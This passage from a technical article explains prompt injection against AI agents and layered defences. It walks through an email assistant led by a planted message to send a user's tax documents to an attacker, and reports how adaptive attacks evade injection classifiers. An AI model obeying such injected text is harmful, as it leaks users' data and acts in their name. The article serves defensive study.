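# Layered defences against prompt injection and how quickly each layer can be updated

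## What prompt injection is and where defences can sit

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a language model. The attacker places instructions in content that the system processes, such as a web page or an email, to make the system act against its user or the company that operates it. The term dates from 2022. The attack became more dangerous as developers moved from chatbots to agents, which are language models that carry out a task by calling tools, such as a mailbox, a browser or a payment service, and reading the results. An injected instruction can make an agent send money or delete files, whereas a chatbot would only give a bad answer.

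In a direct injection, the attacker types the instructions into the application, usually to override the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. In an indirect injection, a third party plants them in outside content that the system later fetches. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. The paper describes many ways to deliver it, such as putting invisible text on a web page, emailing the victim's assistant, hiding the instructions in an image, or planting a short injection that makes the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

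The attacker does not have to choose victims. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 points out that a single malicious text on a public page can compromise any agent that processes the page. Criminals have also begun to try email. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails aimed at both the human recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. This is evidence that attackers have tried the method, but not that it has worked.

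### An email assistant, step by step

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the company's browser agent, describes a hypothetical case. A user asks an assistant to summarise unread mail. One of the messages comes from an attacker and contains an instruction to forward the user's tax documents to an address the attacker controls.

The assistant works in a loop. Software gives the model a context, meaning all the text that the model takes into account, and the model produces an action. If the action is a tool call, the software runs it, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model produces an answer without a tool call. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, set this out in symbols. In a slightly simplified form, with *s* for the system prompt, *u* for the user's request, *a* for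 actions and *o* for the observations that tools return, the context at the third step is

(*s*, *u*, *a*₁, *o*₁, *a*₂, *o*₂).

In the email case, *a*₁ is the call that fetches the unread messages and *o*₁ is their text, including the attacker's instruction. The instruction is then part of every later context. If the model ignores it, the next action is the summary and the loop ends. If the model follows it, *a*₂ is a search for tax documents, *o*₂ contains the documents, and *a*₃ is a call that sends them to the attacker. The software runs that call with the user's credentials, so the mail server receives what looks like an ordinary request from the account's owner. The model may still write the summary afterwards, in which case the user gets what they asked for and has no reason to look in the sent folder.

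### Why refusing everything also fails

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to make the model produce something its developer trained it to refuse, so a refusal solves the problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) adds that jailbreaks usually concern content that is harmful to the public, while injections usually harm particular users by leaking their data or acting in their name.

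Under indirect injection, the user's task is legitimate, and the attacker's text arrives mixed with material the agent needs. He and colleagues therefore check whether the agent in each attacked run carried out the attacker's task and whether it finished the user's. An assistant that halts at the first suspicious message protects the tax documents but leaves the mail unsummarised. Worse, anyone who knows the user's address could disable such an assistant by sending it one suspicious email.

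An agent also cannot simply ignore everything in outside content that resembles an instruction. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test environment for agents, includes a task in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, so the agent has to take the payee and the amount from that file. The more the user leaves open in this way, the more room an attacker has. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates its own attacks, includes results for banking tasks on the model Gemini 2.5 Flash without any defence. The attacker succeeded in 13.9% of cases where the user had specified the task fully, and in 66.7% where the user had left the choice of action to the agent.

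### One stream of text

Prompt injection persists because a language model receives the system prompt, the user's request and the attacker's email as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), from which it predicts the next token. Developers can mark where outside content begins and ends, and train the model to give the user's request priority. But the markers are part of the same text, and the model follows them only because of its training. Nothing in its architecture prevents a sentence in an email from having the same effect on the output as a sentence from the user.

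Prompt injection resembles an older attack, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database code into a web form and a badly written website passes it to the database, which runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep code and input apart so that the database never interprets input as code. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against expecting a similar remedy for prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, its technical director for platforms research, wrote that current language models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, and that prompt injection may well never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be. On this view, detectors, training and markers all try to add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying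 technology lacks.

David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. The email assistant fits this description because it can open the mailbox and the attacker cannot. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he thinks they cannot fix this one. He therefore advises designers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, to rely more on safeguards that contain no language model, and to reconsider using a language model at all where the remaining risk is intolerable. OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in agents that people trust, takes a similar view. It compares prompt injection to online scams and considers it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

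This argument is about guarantees, not how often attacks succeed. A model without a hard boundary may still ignore nearly every injection, but the actual rate has to be measured.

A second difficulty would remain even if detectors were much better at interpreting text. As *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) notes, the text of an injection is often harmless by itself and malicious only in the context of the task. For example, any accountant might write "Please forward last year's tax documents to this address." *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the problem as one of authority, in which outside content influences the agent although its source has no right to direct it. A detector cannot determine from the wording alone who has that right.

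### Four places to interrupt the attack

Between the arrival of the attacker's email and the departure of the tax documents, a defence can act at four points.

An injection classifier, separate from the model, can score a message for signs of injection before the model reads it. If the score is high, the system can block the message or attach a warning.

Developers can defend the model itself through training. In adversarial training, they train the model further on attacks that succeeded against it, so that it learns to treat an instruction in an email it is summarising as part of the email and to carry on with the summary.

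After the model proposes to send the documents, an action check can judge the tool call before the software runs it. The judge may be another model or the user. For example, OpenAI's browser agent asks the user to confirm before it sends an email.

Finally, defences can sit in the fixed limits on the account and the network, which ordinary software enforces without trying to recognise an attack. For example, an account might be able to read mail but not send it, or a network rule might block unknown destinations.

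The layers differ in the judgement they require. A classifier has to detect the attack in the text, and a trained model has to resist it there. An action check can ignore the email's wording and test only whether this user, who asked for a summary, would want tax documents sent to a stranger. A fixed control, such as denying the assistant permission to send mail, requires neither kind of judgement, but it also restricts honest users, who can't have the assistant answer an invitation.

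The layers also differ in what a developer has to change when a new attack appears. The exposure window is the time between the first use of a new attack and when a working fix protects users. A fixed control that already prevents the harmful action may leave no window, while the other layers may need a new rule, a new classifier or a new version of the model.

### How to measure a defence

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. The rate is hard to interpret unless its unit is stated, because the rate per attempt can differ greatly from the rate per scenario. In one of Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios, against the model with extended reasoning and no additional safeguards. The attacker succeeded in 0.56% of attempts, but it succeeded at least once in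 13 of the 40 scenarios (32.5%).

Some evaluations report the chance of at least one success within *k* attempts. If each attempt independently had the same chance *p* of success, this would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. In practice the figure tends to be lower, because attacks succeed often against some targets and rarely against others. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 post from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes five attack tasks that CAISI staff tried 25 times each on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, the rate after 25 would have been almost 100%.

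Which success rate matters depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants one particular person's tax documents can send that person fifteen differently worded emails, so the relevant rate is the chance that at least one of the fifteen succeeds. An attacker who will take anybody's documents can send one email to each of 15,000 assistants, so the relevant rate is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. At 0.2% per attempt, the attack would compromise about 30 assistants.

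Detectors need two further measures because they can make two kinds of error. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that a detector flags. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of attacks or dangerous actions that it lets through. A stricter threshold lowers the miss rate but raises the false positive rate. The effect of false positives is easy to underestimate because most mail is harmless. With a false positive rate of 1%, a user who receives 100 harmless emails a day gets about one false alarm a day, perhaps for months before the first real attack.

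The last group of measures concerns the user's task. Benign utility is the share of tasks that the agent completes without an attack. Utility under attack is the share it completes when an injection is present, which reveals defences that stop attacks by making the agent abandon the task. Debenedetti and colleagues count a task only if the agent also avoids the attacker's side effects, whereas He and colleagues count any task the agent finishes and record the attacker's success separately. Under the second definition, an assistant that summarises the mail but also forwards the tax documents still scores well on utility.

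*AutoDojo* gives an example of why no single measure is enough. A fixed set of attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against the undefended model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. Adding a detector called PIGuard reduced that rate to zero, but it also reduced benign utility from 89.5% to 54.4%. When the benchmark generated new attacks against the defended model, 8.2% succeeded.

### Fixed test sets and adaptive attackers

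That last figure reflects the distinction between fixed test sets and adaptive attackers, which affects almost every published number in this field. A fixed test set contains attacks written in advance. It is easy to run and makes models easy to compare, but it can only measure resistance to known attacks. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defence. He and colleagues separate two senses of "adaptive". An attacker may know how the defence works and design around it, or may query the system repeatedly and refine the attack after each failure. Many real attackers could do both.

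The two kinds of test can give very different results. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive methods to attack twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original evaluations had reported rates near zero. CAISI found a similar gap on a smaller scale. The strongest existing attack succeeded against its test model 11% of the time, while the strongest new attack that red-teamers developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had not used during development. NIST, the US standards institute to which CAISI belongs, recommends competitions in which people attack real models, since real adversaries also tailor their techniques to the target.

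A high success rate in adaptive tests may overstate the risk that an ordinary user faces. Anthropic describes its threat model as deliberately permissive, because the attacker optimises directly against the test scenarios and gets many attempts at each. An outsider who writes to a stranger's email assistant usually does not know how it is set up, and each failed message may be noticed. A low success rate is still not an upper limit on the risk, because it covers only the attackers who took part.

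## How injection classifiers work and what they miss

In the email assistant, an injection classifier sits between the mailbox and the model. It scores each message, and ordinary software responds according to the score. The classifier does not carry out the user's task or call any tools.

### One email, from raw text to response

The software first has to give the classifier the same content that the model will receive. An email can contain markup, attachments and invisible characters, and if the classifier gets only the visible text, instructions hidden elsewhere go unchecked. Detecting instructions inside images requires either text recognition or a detector that works on the image itself. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) mentions one such detector, SnapGuard, which examines screenshots of web pages.

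Many systems also clean the text before scoring it. *Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline* (Rao, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that converts text to lower case, replaces emoji with words, and deletes punctuation, numbers and common words. This undoes some disguises, but it can also delete signs of an attack, such as invisible characters or links to remote images, so systems check for those with separate written rules.

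Long texts are then split, because small classifiers accept only short inputs. The two small open detectors described in Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M* model card accept up to 512 tokens, or a few hundred words. Meta advises developers to split longer inputs into segments and scan them in parallel. Rao and colleagues let the pieces overlap, so that a cut is less likely to divide an instruction, and block the whole text if any piece looks malicious. This rule increases false alarms. If each piece independently had a false positive rate *f*, a harmless document of *n* pieces would trigger an alarm with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*, or about 18% for 20 pieces and an *f* of 1%. Pieces of one document resemble each other, so the real figure is probably lower, but it will still exceed 1%.

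Leaving long texts unsplit may be worse. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran detectors with their default settings on texts of different lengths in *PIArena*, a platform for comparing attacks and defences. With Meta's Prompt Guard in place, a fixed attack that combines several known tricks never succeeded in short passages from the question-answering set SQuAD. In long government reports it succeeded in 83% of cases, compared with 89% without any defence, so the detector had almost no effect there. With PIGuard, a similar detector, the attack's success rate rose from 0% to 72%. PIGuard, too, was trained on texts of at most 512 tokens, and the detectors probably never received the part of the report that contained the attack.

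For each piece, a typical classifier produces two raw scores, *z*ₘ for "malicious" and *z*ᵦ for "benign", and converts them into a single number between 0 and 1:

*p* = exp(*z*ₘ) / (exp(*z*ₘ) + exp(*z*ᵦ)).

The software compares *p* with a threshold. Meta's sample code chooses the label with the higher score, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5. *PIGuard onnx*, an unofficial repackaging of PIGuard, recommends 0.9 because 0.5 blocks too much harmless text. Guardrails AI's *Prompt Injection Detector* (2025), which prompts a language model for the score, uses 0.8 by default. These thresholds are not comparable between detectors because each detector spreads its scores differently. A developer has to choose the threshold by measuring errors on the kind of content the agent will read.

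If the score exceeds the threshold, the system can block the content, remove the suspicious passage, or pass the email on with a warning. In the *PIArena* tests of detectors, a flagged text produced a fixed rejection message instead of an answer, so one flagged newsletter would leave the user with no summary at all. PISanitizer removes the suspicious passage and lets the model read the rest. It left the average task score unchanged at 74% when there was no attack and limited the success rate of a standard fixed attack to 4%, but Geng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks succeeded 86% of the time. A false warning does the user little harm, so a false positive rate that is too high for blocking may be acceptable for warnings, but the protection then depends on the model acting on the warning.

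### What the main designs learn from and what they cost

Written rules need no training data. A person writes patterns for wording that attackers often use, such as a request to disregard earlier instructions, and software searches each text for them. This takes very little computing, and the log can record which rule matched. Munirathinam, an independent researcher who created the open-source tool prompt-shield, tested its rules on 8,276 attacks from three public benchmarks that were not used in designing it. The rules caught about 92% of the attacks that openly overrode earlier instructions and about 99% of those that tried to extract data. They caught only 35% to 45% of subtle indirect injections, which contain no such wording.

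A similarity store holds known attacks, each converted into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software converts incoming text the same way and flags it if it is close enough to a stored attack. It can therefore catch a reworded version of a stored attack and show the developer which one it resembles. Munirathinam points out that it cannot catch an attack whose meaning is new to the store.

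Statistical classifiers learn from labelled examples of attacks and harmless text. The simplest kind, which Rao and colleagues use, counts the words and short phrases in a prompt, gives more weight to those that are rare elsewhere, and adds up a learned score for each. It runs on an ordinary processor. Most current detectors instead start from a small language model that has already learned general language patterns, which helps them with paraphrases. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 comes in versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). On an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, the smaller version takes 19.3 milliseconds to score 512 tokens and the larger takes 92.4. Meta's *Prompt Guard* guide suggests the smaller one for developers with limited computing resources who only need English.

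Meta's results also show why a detector's headline score can mislead. A common one is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. The first Prompt Guard had an AUC of 0.987, and the 86-million version of its successor has 0.998. With the threshold set for a false positive rate of 1%, however, the first model caught only 21.2% of attacks, while the successor's 86-million version caught 97.5% and its 22-million version 88.7%. Meta measured all this on a private set of English jailbreaks, so the figures do not apply to indirect injections. On the agent tasks of *AgentDojo*, with thresholds that reduced the agent's utility by 3%, the 86-million version prevented 81.2% of attacks and the 22-million version 78.4%.

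A language-model judge needs no special training. The developer writes a prompt that asks a general model whether a text is an injection, and can change the prompt at any time. The disadvantages are cost and delay. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, compared GPT-4o in this role with their own small classifier, an early version of PIGuard. GPT-4o averaged 85.5% accuracy across attacks and two kinds of harmless text, and the classifier averaged 83.5%, but GPT-4o took 7.9 seconds per text and the classifier took 15 milliseconds. GPT-4o is an old model, so its accuracy is a poor guide to that of current judges, but a large model will generally still cost more than a small one.

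A judge also has to be designed to detect injections. In Rao and colleagues' comparison, ShieldGemma, a two-billion-parameter moderation model, let 97.8% of the harmless prompts through but blocked fewer than 5% of the attacks. More fundamentally, a judge is a language model that reads the attacker's text, so the attacker can try to manipulate the judge as well as the agent.

DataSentinel uses this weakness as a test. According to Nasr and colleagues, the software gives a detector model the suspect text along with a trivial task, such as repeating a secret word. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text has probably changed its behaviour, and the software flags the text. The test checks the text's effect on the model rather than its wording. However, each check requires running a language model once, and in the *PIArena* tests DataSentinel raised many false alarms on long documents.

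The last design reads the main model's internal activations, the numbers that each layer of the model computes for each token. The model computes them anyway, so the extra work is small. Most of the detailed evidence concerns jailbreaks. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes a detector called RTV that starts from a "refusal direction", a pattern in the activations that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. For a new prompt *x*, RTV measures how closely the activations *h* align with the refusal direction *r* at layer *l* and token position *p*:

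*F*(*l*, *p*) = cos(*r*ₗ, *h*ₗ,ₚ(*x*)).

It does this at three layers for each of the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers. Harmless prompts and openly harmful ones each produce a typical profile, and a jailbreak tends to match neither. The developers therefore need no jailbreak examples to calibrate the detector, so it depends less on known attacks than a trained classifier does.

*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that another activation-based defence stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks in a test and left 94 of 100 harmless prompts undisturbed. Here too, setting the threshold to stop more jailbreaks would disturb more harmless prompts. It is unclear whether these designs would work equally well against indirect injection, because a request to forward a document is not harmful in itself and so may leave no trace along a refusal direction. Developers who use a closed model through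 a provider's interface usually can't read its activations.

### Why most alarms are false

Whatever the design, rare attacks create a problem that accuracy figures tend to hide. Suppose that an agent service processes 1,000,000 tool results, of which 100 contain injections, and that a detector has 90% recall (it catches 90% of attacks) and a false positive rate of 1%. The detector then raises

- 100 × 0.90 = 90 true alarms, and
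- 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999 false alarms.

Of the 10,089 alarms, 0.9% are real attacks. At one minute per alarm, a person would need 168 hours, or more than four working weeks, to find those 90 attacks, and the detector would have missed another ten.

In general, if a share π of all items are attacks, the recall is *r* and the false positive rate is *f*, the share of alarms that are real (the precision) is

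π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*).

When attacks are rare, better recall hardly changes precision. Even a detector that caught all 100 injections would have a precision just below 1%. Reducing false positives has a much larger effect. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, about 8% of alarms would be real. For half of them to be real, the detector would have to flag no more than one in about 11,000 harmless items.

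Rao and colleagues report a specificity of 96.5% for their classifier, but this is the share of attacks it blocked, because they define harmless prompts as the positive class. The classifier let 87.04% of harmless prompts through and wrongly blocked the other 12.96%. Specificity usually means the share of harmless items that a detector lets through, so a reader who assumed that definition would infer a false positive rate of 3.5%, or about 35,000 false alarms in the example. Rao and colleagues interpret the figure this way at one point in their discussion, but the definition they give with their results rules it out.

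With those rates, the classifier would catch 96 or 97 of the 100 injections and raise about 129,587 false alarms. Roughly one alarm in 1,340 would be real. In the authors' own test, about 94% of alarms were real, because the test set contained roughly two attacks for every harmless prompt. The classifier's error rates are the same in both calculations, and only the share of attacks differs. (The comparison is itself a simplification, since the authors tested prompts and not tool results.)

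The figure of 100 attacks in a million is only an illustration, and the real rate will vary between services and over time. A detector with low precision can still be useful. In the first example, a flagged item is about 89 times as likely as an average item to contain an injection. That is enough to justify a minor response, such as a warning or a closer automatic check, but it is a poor basis for blocking.

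### Over-defence

In practice, false positives are concentrated in harmless text that resembles an attack, rather than spread evenly over all harmless text as in the arithmetic. Researchers call this over-defence. The word "ignore" appears in many of the attacks used to train a classifier and few of the harmless texts, so the classifier can learn to rely on that word alone. Li and Liu describe a programmer asking whether it is safe to ignore a warning in some code. ProtectAI's version 2, a popular open detector, classified such a question as an injection.

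The NotInject benchmark measures this problem with 339 harmless sentences that contain trigger words, which are words typical of attacks. A third of the sentences contain one trigger word, a third contain two and a third contain three. To find these words, the researchers compared word frequencies in collections of attacks and harmless prompts, and selected words that ranked much higher among the attacks. A language model and three people with security expertise removed irrelevant words. GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless sentences around the remaining words, and the researchers checked the sentences by hand.

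The first Prompt Guard let through only three of the 339 harmless sentences in NotInject, or 0.88%. ProtectAI's detector let through 56.6%. A high score on NotInject is not enough to show that a detector works, because one that never raises an alarm would score 100%. Llama Guard 3, a content-safety model, let through 99.7% of the harmless sentences but caught only 28.3% of the attacks in the accompanying tests.

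Li and Liu then tried to remove the shortcut from their own classifier. After training it once, they fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single word cannot be an attack, so any word the classifier flagged revealed a bias. They generated 1,000 harmless sentences containing those words, added them to the training data and retrained the classifier from scratch. It then correctly classified 87.3% of NotInject sentences as harmless, up from 64.3%, and caught 77.4% of attacks, up from 76.0%. Li, Liu and two other authors published the work in 2025 as *PIGuard*, which is now also the detector's name.

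This is a large improvement, but the classifier still wrongly flagged about 14% of the harmless items from two other test sets. When the researchers added training examples in 17 formats that attackers use, such as emails and spreadsheets, the classifier caught more attacks (76.0% instead of 70.2%) but passed fewer NotInject sentences (64.3% instead of 75.2%). Retraining a detector after a new attack could therefore make it flag more harmless text.

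Meta reduced over-defence differently in Prompt Guard 2, by adding a training penalty for overconfident scores on harmless text and by narrowing the definition of an attack. The first version had a separate "injection" label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions unintentionally. Meta dropped the label because it found this objective "too broad to be useful". The second version flags only text that explicitly attempts to override earlier instructions. Mozilla.ai, which maintains a toolkit for running such detectors, reports in its *Prompt Guard* documentation that version 2 flagged only 3.2% of the NotInject sentences in its test.

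The narrower definition makes the detector perform worse on some collections of attacks. Mozilla.ai measured 97% recall on a collection called Gandalf, but an F1 score of only 0.24 on another from the company deepset. F1 combines recall and precision, and a score of 0.24 means that at least one of them was 24% or less. Munirathinam found the same trade-off when trying to catch more attacks. A new component of prompt-shield, which looks for sequences of words similar to those in known attacks, raised the F1 score on the deepset collection from 0.03 to 0.38, but it also raised the false positive rate on NotInject from 0.9% to 3.8%.

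### The same sentence in two contexts

Better training can reduce a classifier's false alarms on the word "ignore", which is usually harmless. It can't help with the earlier sentence about forwarding last year's tax documents, because whether that sentence is an injection depends on who wrote it and what the user asked for. If the user types it, it is an instruction. If the user's accountant writes it and the user has asked the assistant to deal with the accountant's requests, the assistant should follow it. If a stranger writes it in an email that the user only wanted summarised, it is an injection.

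A classifier that receives only the text has to give the sentence the same score in all three cases, so it must either block the accountant or let the stranger through. Where the harmless use is far more common, a classifier trained to minimise errors will learn to pass the sentence. Prompt Guard 2 should pass it by design, since the sentence does not try to override anything.

Detectors can do better if they also receive the user's request and the origin of the text. In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) generated test cases that account for the application's context and trained a detector on them. They report large reductions in both misses and false alarms on their own data. But context helps only if it settles who has authority. If the user writes "deal with whatever my accountant needs" and the attacker has copied the accountant's name and style, the detector has to decide whether the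 sender is genuine, which is a different task from recognising an injection.

Some attacks contain no instruction for a classifier to detect. Geng and colleagues tested attacks that plant a false answer to the user's factual question in the documents the system retrieves. The attacker wants the model to do what the user asked and answer from those documents. These attacks succeeded 81% of the time without a defence, 81% with PIGuard, 74% with Prompt Guard and 44% with DataSentinel. To stop them, a detector would have to know that the answer is false. Strictly speaking, this is disinformation rather than injection, but a user whose agent acts on a false bank account number will suffer the same loss.

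### Why recall on known attacks does not carry over

A detector's recall depends on the mix of attacks in the test set. If a share *w*ᵢ of the attacks belongs to family *i*, and the detector catches a share *r*ᵢ of that family, the overall recall is the sum of *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ over all families. The same prompt-shield rules caught 85% of attacks on one benchmark, 64% on another and 55% on a third.

A detector's recall depends on the mix of attacks it faces, and the attacker chooses that mix. Suppose a detector catches 92% of open overrides and 40% of subtle injections. Its recall is 66% on a test set with equal numbers of both, but 40% against an attacker who knows about the gap and sends only subtle injections. Recall on the detector's worst attack family is what matters against such an attacker, and that family may be missing from the test set because nobody has invented it yet.

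Trained detectors can also miss unfamiliar attacks because they learn whatever distinguishes the attacks from the harmless texts in their training data, including incidental differences in style. One detector in prompt-shield looks for abrupt changes in writing style within a document. It had an F1 score of 1.0 on a synthetic benchmark that the developer released with it. On 50 newly generated business documents, 30 of which contained paraphrased injections, it scored 0. The set is small, and a language model wrote the documents from templates, but the drop from 1.0 to 0 suggests that the benchmark measured how well the detector matched the benchmark's own style.

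The *PIArena* results allow the same comparison for better-known detectors. On two older general benchmarks, Prompt Guard and PIGuard reduced attack success to 0%. On *PIArena*'s own 13 datasets, where the injected tasks fit the surrounding text, a standard fixed attack succeeded in 25% of cases against Prompt Guard and 22% against PIGuard. Geng and colleagues also used an adaptive attacker, a language model that repeatedly rewrote each injection based on how the defence responded. The table gives the averages. Utility is the average task score without an attack, and the other columns give the share of test cases in which the attacker's task was completed.

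| Detector | Utility without attack | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 72% | 99% |
| Prompt Guard | 66% | 25% | 92% |
| PIGuard | 72% | 22% | 79% |
| DataSentinel | 55% | 12% | 45% |
| Attention Tracker | 15% | 0% | 1% |

Attention Tracker, which looks for unusual patterns in the main model's attention to the text, was the only detector to withstand the adaptive attacker. It did so by flagging most of the harmless text too, so utility fell to 15%, and to zero on several datasets. False alarms also partly explain DataSentinel's lower attack rate. PIGuard disrupted ordinary use the least but let most adaptive attacks through. Geng and colleagues cite the 2024 release of Prompt Guard, so version 2 might do better.

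These rates depend on the main model as well as the detector. An attack succeeds only if it passes the detector and the main model then follows it, so the success rate is the chance of passing the detector multiplied by the chance that the model follows an attack that has passed. The main model in these tests was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model that followed almost every adaptive injection when it had no defence. In the *AutoDojo* tests described earlier, adaptive attacks succeeded only 8.2% of the time against a stronger model behind the same detector, PIGuard. The two benchmarks also use different attackers and tasks, so the gap can't be attributed to the model alone. Still, a developer can't assume that a detector's attack success rate in one system will hold in another.

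Other, smaller tests from 2026 had similar results. Munirathinam attacked two of prompt-shield's detectors with full knowledge of how they work. One had caught 19 of 20 attacks but caught none of 20 adapted versions. The other, a style detector, fell from a 100% detection rate to 0%, although prompt-shield's full set of detectors still caught all 20 inputs designed to evade the style detector.

The broadest evidence is from October 2025, when attacks by Nasr and colleagues succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of four detectors and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. They still call detectors a "useful—but limited" part of a broader defence, because detectors are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Meta also warns in Prompt Guard's model card that attackers may develop attacks specifically to get past it.

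## How a classifier is updated when a new attack appears

Attackers can search for whatever a detector misses, so the company that runs it has to keep updating it. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Cisco does this for the detectors it supplies to customers. The paper argues that defenders should spend less effort building the best possible detector at one moment and more on updating it quickly, much as antivirus companies do.

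Suppose attackers disguise the email that asks the assistant for tax documents in a new way, as a routine compliance notice. The training data contained nothing similar, so the classifier lets the emails through. Before the classifier can stop them, the company has to notice the attack, label it, collect or generate more examples, change the classifier, reset its threshold, test it and release it.

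### Noticing and labelling the attack

Victims may never notice an attack, so companies also search for attacks themselves. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) lists four sources: staff who attack Google's products, automated attack tools, outside researchers whom Google pays for reports, and attacks that others have published.

Cisco collects research papers and security news every night and gives each reported attack a priority score:

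*P* = (*T* + 0.5*M* + *S* + 0.5*E*) / 3.

Here *T* is the priority of the attack technique, *M* the priority of the affected models, *S* the credibility of the source and *E* the ease of carrying out the attack. The score ranges from 0 to 5, and analysts review reports that exceed a threshold. Research papers that have not been peer reviewed get a low credibility score. If each component runs up to 5, an attack with *T* = 5, *M* = 4 and *E* = 5 scores 4.8 when the source is fully credible and 3.5 when *S* is 1. A serious attack could therefore wait longer for review if it first appeared in a preprint.

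Analysts then have to confirm the attack. At Google, they reproduce it, check whether it is already in their catalogue, classify it by technique and impact, and assign it to an owner.

Swanda and colleagues point out that errors in the labels of harmless text must be rarer than the false positives a company is willing to accept. Suppose the company wants a false positive rate of 0.1%, but 0.5% of its "harmless" test items are really attacks. A perfect detector would flag those items and appear to have a false positive rate of 0.5%. Cisco combines labels from several language models, human reviewers, existing rules and the original data sources, and sends borderline cases and alarms from real customers to people for review.

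Training a classifier on indirect injections may cause false positives even when the labels are correct. A classifier that receives only the text can't tell a malicious compliance notice from a genuine one, so training on malicious notices may make it flag genuine ones.

### Turning one example into many

One example is too little to train on, so developers generate variants. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) call this proliferation in *Rapid Response*. They show a language model one successful attack, ask it to summarise the strategy, and then ask it to write a new attack that uses the same strategy for a different harmful purpose. For the email assistant, the variants might keep the compliance notice but change the sender, the documents and the wording. Cisco instead writes each new technique as a small program that can apply it to a long list of harmful requests.

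The variants have to differ in ways that make them harder to detect. Chen, Aranda and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE*, tested three kinds of alteration on ProtectAI's detector: rewording the text, changing its format (to Markdown, for example), and making small changes to capitals, spacing and punctuation. Rewording reduced the detector's accuracy the most, from 96% to about 65%. The other two reduced it to a little over 70%.

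Chen and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks altered the harmless examples in the same way. Otherwise the detector could learn to treat odd spacing as a sign of an attack, as earlier classifiers did with the word "ignore".

### Six ways to change the detector

The lightest change is to add a written rule. Cisco writes its rules in YARA, a tool originally designed to identify malware, which can combine text patterns with conditions such as "and" and "or". A rule's effect is easy to predict, because software can search all stored traffic for the pattern and list what the rule would newly block. Google also uses pattern rules as quick fixes. A rule for the compliance notice could look for a phrase that all the reported emails share. It would fail once the attackers changed the phrase, and it would also block genuine notices if the phrase is common in business.

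If the detector is a language-model judge, the company can edit its instructions. Gavish reports that Google repeatedly refines such instructions against newly generated attacks. The edited instructions can describe the idea behind an attack, so they may catch rewordings that a rule would miss. However, the judge applies the same instructions to every email, so a sentence added to catch one attack can change its verdict on unrelated mail.

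Developers can also add examples to the judge's prompt. In the version that Peng and colleagues tested, software searches a collection of known attacks for the five most similar to the incoming text and places them in the prompt. Developers only need to add a new attack to the collection to update the detector. The extra text makes each check longer, and the examples help only if the software retrieves relevant ones.

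Updating a classifier that runs on embeddings requires a little training. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent texts, the same kind a similarity store uses, and the classifier learns a boundary between attacks and harmless texts from them. Refitting moves the boundary but leaves the embedding model unchanged. If that model gives malicious and genuine compliance notices almost identical embeddings, no boundary will separate them well.

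Fine-tuning changes the detector model, so the model can learn distinctions the old version did not make, but its score for any other text can also change. Many developers limit the change with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed.

The biggest change is to replace the base model, the pre-trained model from which the detector starts. This can help when the old base model handles the language or encoding of an attack poorly. But the developers then have to retrain the detector on all of its predecessor's training data, and they can't assume that any of the old scores or thresholds still apply.

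### The *Rapid Response* experiment

The main early evidence on how well such updates work comes from a November 2024 study by Peng and colleagues, which concerns jailbreaks rather than prompt injections. The researchers protected GPT-4o, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 with Llama Guard 2, a detector that checks the user's prompt. They attacked each system with six jailbreak strategies and prepared a variant of each strategy that the defenders did not see.

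| Strategy | How it works | Unseen variant |
|---|---|---|
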